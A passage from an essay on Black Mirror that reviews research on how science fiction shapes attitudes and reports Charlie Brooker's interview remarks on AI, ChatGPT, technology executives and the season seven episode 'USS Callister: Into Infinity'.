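Free Malaysia Today's *How ‘Black Mirror’ could make you feel more connected to humanity* (2025) reported a more positive result. Researchers followed 543 students for two months and found that those who regularly watched or read science fiction felt more awe over time and identified more strongly with humanity as a whole. The students reported on science fiction in general, much of which is more awe-inspiring than "Smithereens".

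None of these studies tested "Smithereens" or "Hated in the Nation", but together they suggest that a story can make people care about a character much more easily than it can change their opinion of a technology. If so, science fiction may have misled the public about AI somewhat less than some people fear, and Brooker's stories may do little to correct the misconceptions people do have.

### Brooker on AI and billionaires

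Brooker doesn't seem to expect his stories to change opinions. In The News Agents' *Charlie Brooker on anxiety, AI and Black Mirror* (2025), he said the series exists to "predominantly entertain" and that viewers recoil when they feel something is telling them what to think. Critics of "Smithereens" might say they felt the episode was doing that.

AI was his greatest worry by then. He compared it to a tsunami whose first waves were reaching the beach, though he also thought it could be a remarkable tool. He mostly feared that people would lose track of what is real and that writers would lose their work. He said ChatGPT made him feel threatened because it was a free version of himself that anyone could boss around at any hour. He didn't think such programs wrote better than he did, but thought they might soon.

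The seventh season, released that April, includes a technology boss who is much easier to hate than Bauer. James Walton, the chief executive in "USS Callister: Into Infinity", has never played the game that made his company rich, uses illegal equipment to clone a colleague's mind and ends the episode under arrest. In *Black Mirror's Jimmi Simpson Says He Drew Inspiration From Elon Musk*, Simpson, who plays Walton, told Moon that he wanted to explore someone "unable or unwilling" to see the damage he causes. That would also describe Bauer before his crisis. But Walton first appeared in 2017, two years before "Smithereens", so he is weak evidence that Brooker has become harsher towards such men.

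Brooker's remarks about them that month were mostly jokes. In Interview Magazine's *Black Mirror Creator Charlie Brooker on Drones, Rabbit Holes, and Broligarchy*, he said he didn't know much about Sam Altman, who looked to him like a man walking past the window. He wondered how nerds had gone from being beaten up to "beating everyone else up". Asked about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, he supposed it would make everyone obsolete within an afternoon, which he said might be better than what was already happening. He expected future drones to be matchbox-sized and able to stab people in the eye.

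He was more serious about why everyone is so angry. He said people feel that the pie "isn't being sliced fairly", but he didn't know how much of that came from corruption, incompetence or a system nobody knows how to change.
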